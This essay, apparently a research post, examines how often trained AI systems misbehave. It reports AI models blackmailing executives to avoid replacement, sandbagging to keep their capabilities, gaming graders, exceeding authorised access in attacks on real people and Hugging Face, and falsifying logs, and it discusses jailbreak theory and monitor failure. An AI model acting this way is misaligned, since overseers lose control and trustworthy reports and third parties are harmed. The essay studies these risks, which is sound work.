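Ordinary training finds networks that generalise, even though there are others that fit the training data and don't. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such networks by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded doing badly on a second set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks classified the training examples almost perfectly but got fewer than 53% of new examples right, when guessing would have got 50%. A network trained in the ordinary way got 98.5% right. The poisoned networks were usually quite close, in parameter space, to the ones that ordinary training finds.

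Some bad networks fit the data, and training can reach them if the objective favours them. Ordinary training comes close to them but ends at better ones. This is encouraging about the risk of getting a bad network by chance, but less so about the risk from flawed objectives, because adding just one term to the objective was enough to ruin the network.

One explanation is that the good networks take up much more of the parameter space. Chris Mingard and colleagues, whose work Carlsmith discusses, treat gradient descent as roughly equivalent to *Bayesian sampling*. Let P(f) be the probability that randomly chosen starting parameters already compute the function f. Then the probability that training produces f, if f fits the data, is approximately

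P(f) / (the sum of P(g) over all functions g that fit the data).

Mingard also cites evidence that P(f) is higher for simpler functions. Carlsmith had not investigated this in depth. If this is right, training in a sense picks parameters at random, rather than functions or goals.

A very small network shows the difference. Suppose a robot decides whether to clean a room by using two sensors, one for dust and one for whether the door is open. Each reads +1 for yes and −1 for no. The robot cleans if

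b + w₁ × dust + w₂ × door

is positive, where b, w₁ and w₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. There are 16 possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs. Six of them, which depend on at most one sensor, have a probability of 1/12 each. Eight functions that depend on both sensors have a probability of 1/16 each. The remaining two, cleaning only when the sensors agree and cleaning only when they disagree, have a probability of zero because this network can't compute them.

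Now suppose the training data covers three of the four possible situations. The robot should clean whenever there is dust, whether the door is open or closed, and should not clean when there is no dust and the door is open. Two functions fit, "clean if there is dust" and "clean if there is dust or the door is closed". If we choose between the functions with equal probability, each has a 50% chance. If we draw parameters at random and keep those that fit, the simpler function has a probability of (1/12)/(1/12 + 1/16), or about 57%.

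This preference for the simpler rule is slight. It would have to be enormously stronger in large networks to explain how they learn addition from 992 examples. We also can't use this approach to estimate what fraction of capable models scheme, because randomly chosen parameters would practically never produce a capable model.

### Reinforcement learning starts from existing behaviour

When developers train a language model to act as an agent, they start from a model that already has many skills rather than from random parameters. That model has first learned to predict text (*pretraining*) and has usually then learned from examples of good responses (*supervised fine-tuning*). The relevant networks are therefore those whose parameters are close to that model's. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes networks specialised for various tasks as dense around pretrained parameters, and proposes searching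 for them by random guessing and checking.

Reinforcement learning then strengthens some of the model's existing behaviours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. People can use it to test claims about which traits will spread instead of arguing about them qualitatively.

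*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple equation for such pressures, inspired by population genetics. In the training method it analyses, each attempt at a problem has an *advantage*, which is positive if its reward is above average and negative if it is below. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Let p be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and let g be the average advantage of those attempts minus the average advantage of the rest. Advantages average out to zero, so attempts with the behaviour have an average advantage of (1 − p)g. They also make up a share p of the attempts, so the behaviour's total push is proportional to p(1 − p)g, and the alternatives get an equal push in the other direction. The log-odds of the behaviour, L = log(p/(1 − p)), therefore change at a rate of

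dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · p(1 − p),

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

A behaviour that the model rarely shows is rarely reinforced, so it spreads slowly at first even if it earns more reward. Suppose a behaviour that starts in 10% of attempts takes 100 batches of training to reach 50%. With the same g, which we assume stays constant, the equation gives these times for rarer behaviours:

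| Starting share | Batches to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | about 810 |
| 0.1% | about 7,600 |

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" pattern. The same factor also slows the decline of rare behaviours that earn less reward. If the behaviour that starts at 1% has an equally large disadvantage, it takes about 760 batches to fall to 0.5%.

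*Beam Model Technical Report* tested the equation by estimating the constant from a single run and comparing predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 runs. It found that a behaviour's frequency after supervised fine-tuning is informative, but that reinforcement learning can change that frequency dramatically. Predictions of these changes were more accurate when they also accounted for how much the reward favoured the behaviour.

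For scheming, the equation depends on how often the model already reasons like a schemer when reinforcement learning begins, and on whether doing so earns it more reward. It doesn't include the number of possible goals that would lead to scheming. If scheming attempts earn exactly as much as honest ones, g is zero, and this kind of selection doesn't change how common scheming is. Having many such goals might make scheming more common at the start, but one would have to measure that in the model.

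Some strategies have an advantage because they work in many different environments, and seeking reward for its own sake is one of them. Based on a toy model, *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity it needs. On a log-log plot of initial frequency against training diversity, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking becomes dominant from those where it doesn't.

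The equation above shows roughly why. Suppose developers can run 1,000 batches. In each environment, the model has a habit that works only there and that it initially uses in 10% of attempts. It also has a general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards, which it initially uses in 1% of attempts and which has the same advantage everywhere. In a single environment, the local habit reaches 50% after 100 batches, long before the general strategy would. If the developers spread the training over 100 environments, each local habit gets only 10 batches and rises from 10% to about 11%. The general strategy is reinforced in all 1,000 batches and passes 50% after about 810. This assumes that what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others, and it ignores competition between the strategies.

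Doing each task as the developers intended is also a general strategy, and it probably starts out much more common than reward-seeking. Varied training should favour it too, wherever the grader rewards what the developers want. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something else, so the prediction depends on how often graders make mistakes that a model can exploit. The outcome also seems to differ between models. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a reward-seeking effect that vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce in the open model Olmo 3.

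## How often do trained systems behave badly when tested or used?

A model's *propensity* for a behaviour is how often it behaves that way in a stated range of situations. Measured propensities for serious misconduct range from zero to nearly 100%, and much of this spread comes from what the researchers did to cause it. Some researchers *build* the flaw in by training a model to have it. Others *provoke* misconduct with a scenario designed to elicit it. Misconduct can also be *unsought*, appearing in ordinary training or in a test of something else. The chatbots that learned from user ratings fall in between, because the training method was ordinary but the simulated users rewarded harmful replies.

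### Models built with a flaw

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. They named the effect *emergent misalignment*. It almost disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code can't be the whole cause.

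This result is an existence proof in a real network, and it refutes the assumption that training on a narrow task changes only how a model does that task. Goldstein and colleagues had to reward bad answers directly to get their poisoned networks, but here the training data contained nothing about the subjects on which the model later behaved badly.

The 20% rate applies to models trained on insecure code. A forecast for deployed models would also need the share of them trained on similar data, which the experiment didn't measure. If that share were one in 1,000, and other models never gave such answers, the overall rate would be 0.02%.

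Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. For one narrow dataset, they varied the learning schedule to see whether training could produce a network that fitted the data just as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example. Broad misalignment may therefore be the usual result of training on such data, rather than a fluke of one run, at least for the schedules they tried. The model's internal activations before the narrow training also partly predicted how aligned its answer to each question would be afterwards. This suggests that the starting model matters here, as it does in reinforcement learning.

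### Scenarios that invite misconduct

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. When the experimenters removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, the models almost never attempted blackmail.

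In another version, Claude Opus 4 had instructions to consider whether it was being tested. It attempted blackmail in about 55% of runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was being tested.

The experimenters supplied the threat, the secret and the means of using it, and gave the model few other ways to avoid the threat. The experiment refutes the claim that safety training always prevents blackmail. But the 96% blackmail rate is weak evidence of how often office assistants in general would blackmail someone, because the experimenters did not draw the scenario at random from real office work.

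Results on later models are mixed. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3, but it still gave auditors falsified measurements and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. The goals in its instructions significantly influenced whether it deceived.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests whether models will sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to behave this way. Using a ratio like this in a forecast requires a base rate, since a doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

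Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the same institute criticise this type of experiment in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. They argue that the ape researchers read human traits into animals, relied too heavily on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory, and they urge people who study scheming to avoid these mistakes. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines the language of such studies and includes Anthropic's blackmail report among its materials.

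One can answer part of this criticism. Blackmail would hurt the executive whatever went on inside the model, so a blackmail rate with a clear denominator is useful even to someone who rejects all talk of motives. The test that removed the threat of replacement was also a controlled comparison rather than an anecdote.

The criticism applies more strongly to claims about what a model believes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during tests, apparently because they believed the systems were simulated. After a longer investigation, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

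### Misconduct that appears during training

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

The model also did things that nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in about half of its responses. The researchers had partly set up the cheating by supplying the documents and choosing the tasks, but they had not sought the sabotage. Both rates come from a model that had already learned to cheat, so they don't show how often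 ordinary training would produce such a model.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model pursues its grader's approval or does what its developers intend. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents that set the two apart. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

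Both copies then worked on coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If a model ignores its grader, these beliefs should not push it towards whatever the grader rewards. The researchers applied the method to two checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that had no safety training.

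| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. The late checkpoint broke the promise nearly as often before it had read any documents, so most of the gap between its rates comes from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended on expecting a reward.

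The same trend appeared, on average, in 14 coding evaluations where the disagreement was about harmless matters such as quotation marks. Sensitivity to the grader's preferences grew during training, while the balance between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

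The rise during the o3 run fits the prediction that training favours strategies that earn reward in many environments. Three hundred attempts give a fairly precise rate for one checkpoint, but they all come from a single training run. A claim about reinforcement learning in general needs a sample of runs. As the previous section mentioned, vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3.

Models also write about their graders without being prompted to. On evaluations designed to detect reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final action targeted the grader in 39–42%, so some of this behaviour doesn't appear in the written reasoning. OpenAI found that by the end of this kind of training, the reasoning about tests and graders was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

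### Security tests that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI measured how well models can hack by asking agents to retrieve a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. Although UK AISI was not testing for misconduct, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*.

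Nine of these ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, or 21% of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none in 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

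UK AISI also counted 19 separate actions, but most of them belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent. The runs were not fully independent either, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted bounds. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

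The institute then replayed the worst run in simulation, restarting it just before the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 went on with the attack in every run they observed. When they asked it directly in the same situation, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. When they added a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

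These rates are much higher than 21% because the replays begin at a point that few runs reach. They measure how hard it is to stop the model once it has settled on an attack, not how often it settles on one.

Five of the six other models in the replays also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

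Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 engages in a kind of "motivated reasoning". Others can check the pattern behind this conclusion, although the term sounds like the human language that Summerfield and colleagues warn about. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. All the invalid arguments they observed favoured the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

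For a broader estimate, they ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which the assigned target was hard to reach but the model could get around the difficulty through an outsider's software. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it didn't |
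|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two zero rates have different implications. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so its rate might rise if attacking were easier. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with each release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already pointed out this trend.

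The rate fell in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5. But those later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's rate is similarly hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

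The measured rate of bad behaviour can depend heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of evaluations, training and other internal work for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It found four incidents, involving seven runs, all in hacking tests where Claude was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access. An earlier search covered only about 141,000 hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and it found six of the seven runs.

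| Reference distribution | Share with a serious attack |
|---|---|
| 481 million internal transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| 141,000 hacking tests with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| Simulated version of a faulty test, Mythos 5 | about 80% |
| The same simulation, Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 | about 30% |

These figures are consistent, because Claude had no reason to attack anything in most of the 481 million transcripts, while the simulated test could not be solved within its rules. The two search results are also minimum estimates, because a search can miss cases, as the earlier one did. None of the rows shows how often customers encounter such behaviour. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in customers' use, because they don't ordinarily tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

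### Seven hundred agents and one discovery

In the same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

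OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each agent was supposed to work alone. The test designers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to attack in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that they recognised was out of bounds, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

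Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) joined the attack. Among the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. The share of all launched agents that joined is far lower; if 20,000 were launched, for example, it would be 3.5%. The 58% covers only agents that had already found a forbidden channel, often because their task was impossible, so it doesn't apply to agents in general.

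The 700 also shouldn't be counted as 700 separate decisions, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, working on similar tasks in the same flawed environment. They also influenced one another. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in work against Hugging Face before one agent found a way to read files on one of its servers and shared it. Participation then rose to more than 90% within hours. Some agents assigned work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator.

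Suppose that in half of all such episodes one agent makes a discovery like this and 90% of the agents join, while in the other half no agent does and 20% join. The average rate is 55%, but any one episode gives a figure close to either 90% or 20%, so it misses the average by about 35 percentage points. With 533 independent agents, the typical error would be about 2 points. A 35-point error is typical of a sample of only two independent agents. Observing more episodes would reduce the error much more than adding agents to the same episode.

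Links between agents also produce much larger incidents, even when the average share of agents that join an attack stays the same. If 533 agents each joined an attack independently with a probability of 55%, the chance that more than 80% of them would join the same one would be practically zero. In the simple model, where the agents are linked, this happens half the time.

METR's percentages are approximate. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, and it warns that the model made mistakes and that its analysis sometimes favoured the agents. METR also didn't investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

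### Which predictions have come true?

Cheating the grader is the best documented of the behaviours that the theorems concern. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in every one of its evaluations of hacking ability, though not necessarily in every run. The OpenAI agents worked out the secret answers to their tasks within hours. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to cheat that check. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers. As in the experiments on o3, their behaviour depended on what they believed about the grader.

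Agents have also sought access and resources as a means to other ends, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to use other people's payment credentials to buy a number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. The OpenAI agents obtained administrator access to an internal software store. These are clear examples of agents pursuing power in a small way, but the investigations don't show how often this happens, and the agents wanted the access for the task they were doing.

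Interference with oversight is less common in the records. At least 20% of the OpenAI agents in METR's transcripts showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded, in what seem to have been small trials. In UK AISI's worst case, when someone questioned the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence in its four incidents.

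The power-seeking theorems centre on the prediction that agents will avoid being shut down. This behaviour has appeared mainly where researchers provoked it, and the blackmail scenario is the clearest example. In a related behaviour, GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed in Apollo Research's tests so that nobody would remove its capabilities. The incidents also contain some evidence against the prediction. Several OpenAI agents ran experiments that crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the other agents. Anthropic reports that Claude tried to stop the task in some cases. One of Anthropic's research models stopped an attack when it realised that the target was real, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

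This doesn't refute the theorems, which concern a single agent that can achieve nothing after shutdown. Many of the OpenAI agents that took these risks had little of their budget left or believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, and hundreds of copies with nearly the same aim would carry on without them. Such an agent loses little by ending its own run and may advance that aim. A forecast about large groups of agents would therefore have to start from what the group can lose, which the shutdown theorems don't model.

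None of these investigations found an agent pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Anthropic saw no evidence of aims beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and the OpenAI agents reasoned mostly about their scores. This is some evidence that current models don't commonly scheme, since many of these agents worked for days with access that a schemer could have used. It is weaker evidence against scheming by a model that would wait for a better opportunity.

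## When is a single bad case enough to worry about?

We should sometimes act on a proof that a bad case exists, even though it doesn't show how often the case will happen. We should act when someone is looking for the bad case, when an optimiser favours it, when people use a system so much that rare events happen every week, or when the first occurrence would do permanent harm.

### When someone is looking for it

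Suppose one message in a trillion from ordinary users makes a chatbot misbehave. An attacker who finds such a message can send it repeatedly and share it with others, so usage logs are a poor guide to the risk. The risk depends more on whether such a message exists and how hard it is to find.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that one always exists under certain assumptions. They describe a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

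P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where α is the weight on the bad source before the user has typed anything. The user's input changes the weights, much as evidence changes the probabilities of two hypotheses. The proof assumes that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the input gets, and that the bad source goes on behaving badly after any input.

Prompt length matters because each sentence can multiply the odds of the bad source relative to the good one. Suppose a sentence can multiply them by up to ten. If α is one in a thousand, three sentences are enough to make the odds about even. Safety training that cuts α a billionfold, to one in a trillion, raises that number only to twelve, because the length that guarantees misbehaviour grows with log(1/α). Generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds three more sentences.

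A limit on input length might therefore help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because shorter inputs than the ones it describes may also produce the bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues also found preliminary signs that RLHF makes the bad source rarer but easier to distinguish, which would partly cancel the benefit of making it rarer.

The paper states its result for any behaviour that the model has some probability of showing, within its framework, but a positive probability isn't enough by itself. Suppose a model writes a harmful sentence once in a million sentences, at random, whatever came before. No input can make this more common. The theorem doesn't apply, because no part of the model consistently behaves badly. It applies to behaviour that is more like a role the model can adopt than a random slip.

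Jailbreaks suggest that real models have such roles. In experiments with Llama 2, behaviour changed with the length of the input roughly as Wolf and colleagues predicted, although they had to use separately trained models as stand-ins for the bad source. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay report in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) that extra filtering made harmful replies rarer but never eliminated them. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining cases may be false alarms.

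### When an optimiser favours it

Optimisation can also find rare cases that nobody wants. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities for best-of-n sampling, which made a reward model's rare errors common in an earlier example. If a model gives a certain kind of bad response with probability p, best-of-n can return one only if there is at least one among the n samples. The probability of this is

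1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model gives a bad response once in 100,000 samples on average, the chance of at least one bad response in 1,000 independent samples is just under 1%. Selecting one response from those 1,000 can therefore make the bad response almost a thousand times as common, if the selection picks a bad response whenever there is one.

It becomes this common only if it scores above all the others. If a share q of the model's responses score higher than the bad ones, the exact probability of returning a bad one is (1 − q)^n − (1 − q − p)^n. For the same p and n:

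| Share of responses that score higher | Chance of returning a bad response |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 270 |
| 1% | about 1 in 2.3 million |

In the last row, selection makes the bad response 23 times rarer. The break-even point is about 0.7%. A rare bad response is therefore a problem for an optimiser mainly when its proxy reward is too high, as in the earlier examples of Goodhart's law.

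Strong optimisation also magnifies small errors in the target. Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, imagines drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping the one furthest from 0.499. With 10 draws, the number kept is in the upper part of the range 51% of the time. This rises to 93% with 1,000 draws and almost 100% with 10,000. Replacing 0.499 with 0.501 gives the same percentages for the lower part. This change of 0.002 hardly matters with 10 draws but reverses the outcome with 10,000.

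One response is to limit the optimisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) presents Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, a proposed alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, and picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1%. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was, so a disaster with a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 can't become more likely than 1 in 1,000. Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it multiplies any probability by at most n. These limits help only if the disaster was rare enough to begin with.

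### When people use a system a billion times

If a system fails once in ten million uses, a billion uses will produce 100 failures on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 10^43.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Even if each of them used a model only once a week, a failure rate of one in ten million uses would mean 120 failures a week, or more than 6,000 a year. That might be acceptable if the model recommends a bad restaurant, but not if it recommends a lethal dose of medicine.

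Correlation can change the pattern of failures without changing the average, as with the linked agents that attacked Hugging Face. Suppose a faulty update causes 12,000 failures in one week out of 100, and the other 99 have none. The average is still 120 a week, but there is a 59% chance of getting through a year without any failures, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. And 12,000 failures in one week may do more damage than the same number spread over two years, for instance if the victims all need the same hospitals. But if the failures have one cause, one repair may be enough to stop them.

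Correlated failures also make backups less useful. If a model and its monitor each fail independently in one case out of 1,000, they both fail in one case out of a million. If they always fail in the same cases, perhaps because they learned from the same data, the monitor catches none of the model's failures.

### When the harm is irreversible

Developers can often fix a flaw after it has caused its first failure. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a setting where this always works, because a small number of decisions by an AI never matters very much. Developers can train the model on the decisions that come up and correct its behaviour before anything irreversible happens. They can focus on average performance, since a rare mistake does little harm. But this only works if AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control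 of resources from people.

Suppose a system is used a million times a day and has a flaw that causes a failure once in ten billion uses. The chance of at least one failure is about 3.6% in the first year and 31% over ten years. If the failure is a wrong invoice, the developers can correct it and fix the flaw. If it destroys something irreplaceable, fixing the flaw doesn't undo the loss. UK AISI could replay its worst incident and study what went wrong because the attack had failed, but nobody could learn from an attack that permanently disabled the people investigating it.

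The probability still matters when a failure is irreversible. A one-in-10^30 chance of a permanent loss may be too small to worry about. But irreversibility means developers need to know the probability before the first failure, when they have the least evidence.

### Assuming the worst as a research method

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) distinguishes several reasons that people often conflate for assuming that things will go badly. One is that something is optimising against you. If ten smart people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a danger that they miss. Blocking some of its strategies also doesn't help much if others would still work.

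Training is different because gradient descent doesn't select models for being dangerous. If a few of the models it could find are dangerous, Shlegeris argues, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". This is right as long as the dangerous models don't get higher reward. If they do, training may favour them, just as a good optimiser would find the policy that cuts the wire to the robot's off switch.

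Other reasons are about where to direct effort. If a hundred independent failures each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, so it may be worth preventing each of them. Shlegeris also considers a model in which the chance of success is a logistic function of progress minus difficulty. In that model, a little progress reduces the chance of disaster about 25 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect. This reason for studying bad scenarios is not evidence that they are likely.

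Another reason to worry about a single bad case is that a method that works under hard conditions will also work under easier ones. This is why cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although usually nobody does. Christiano (2021) takes a similar approach to alignment in *My research methodology*, alternating between proposing a training method and looking for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the method if he finds even one such story.

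Suppose developers train an AI to choose plans by predicting what cameras will show and how people will rate the videos. If the AI understands the world better than those people do, it could secretly acquire resources, tamper with the cameras and show people a fiction that looks better than any real outcome. Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain, and this case is still enough to rule the method out.

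An existence claim based on a story like this can be wrong, and adding detail to the story is a way to find out. In another of Christiano's examples, an AI learned to predict the world by simulating it atom by atom. Christiano dropped this version because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it, which is impossible. A more realistic version, in which the AI's model of the world was less detailed but still alien, raised the same problem that the first version was meant to show.

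Christiano gives practical reasons for working this way. Thinking of one failure is often easier than finding out how an alignment method behaves in practice, and simple imaginary cases are easier to reason about than real networks. The approach also doesn't depend on knowing what future AI will look like. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and expected that even a good one would need a lot of experimental work. He also gave perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments would matter.

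### What the worst case leaves out

Any deployed system can fail, as can any lift, vaccine or human employee. Even Garrabrant, who wants a deep mathematical understanding of AI, calls certainty that a system is safe "an impossibly high standard".

One commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argued that most worst-case assumptions make a problem impossible to solve, and that the option with the best worst case is usually unacceptable. For example, a cleaning robot that never moves won't knock anyone over, but it is useless for cleaning. The commenter was more optimistic that assumptions based on experiments would still hold for much more capable systems.

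Another participant replied that it depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee accurate predictions in every possible world, for the reasons behind the no-free-lunch theorem, but low regret in the worst case is a reasonable goal. The participant hoped that building a robot that doesn't deliberately murder people is also a reasonable goal. This reply seems fair for a few very bad outcomes, but not for every kind of error.

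Looking only at the worst case also hides the size of the risk. One system may fail once in a thousand uses and another once in a billion. Both can fail, but over a billion uses the first will fail about a million times and the second about once. A company that considers only whether a failure exists has no reason to replace the first system with the second.

### A refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle a million refund requests a year. The agent wrongly pays one request in 1,000, at an average cost of €100, so these ordinary errors cost €100,000 a year. A tester discovers a strange message that makes the agent pay any refund a customer asks for. Ordinary customers send something like it once in ten million requests, which would cost the shop €10 a year on average.

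A critic of worst-case reasoning would fix the ordinary errors first, since they cost 10,000 times as much as the strange message. A defender would reply that customers who want refunds they aren't owed won't send messages at random. If one of them finds the strange message and shares it, the agent might pay 5,000 false refunds, costing €500,000, before anyone notices. One such attack every five years would cost as much as all the ordinary errors over the same period.

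The defender is right about the threat, but blocking that message may not be the best use of the shop's money, because other messages probably work too and attackers can look for them. The shop could instead pause the agent after 50 unusual refunds, which would limit the loss from each attack to €5,000, whichever message the attacker used. It would then take 20 attacks a year to match the cost of the ordinary errors, so the critic's priorities would look sensible again. This only works if the pause is outside the agent's control and the test for unusual refunds catches attackers who try to look normal.

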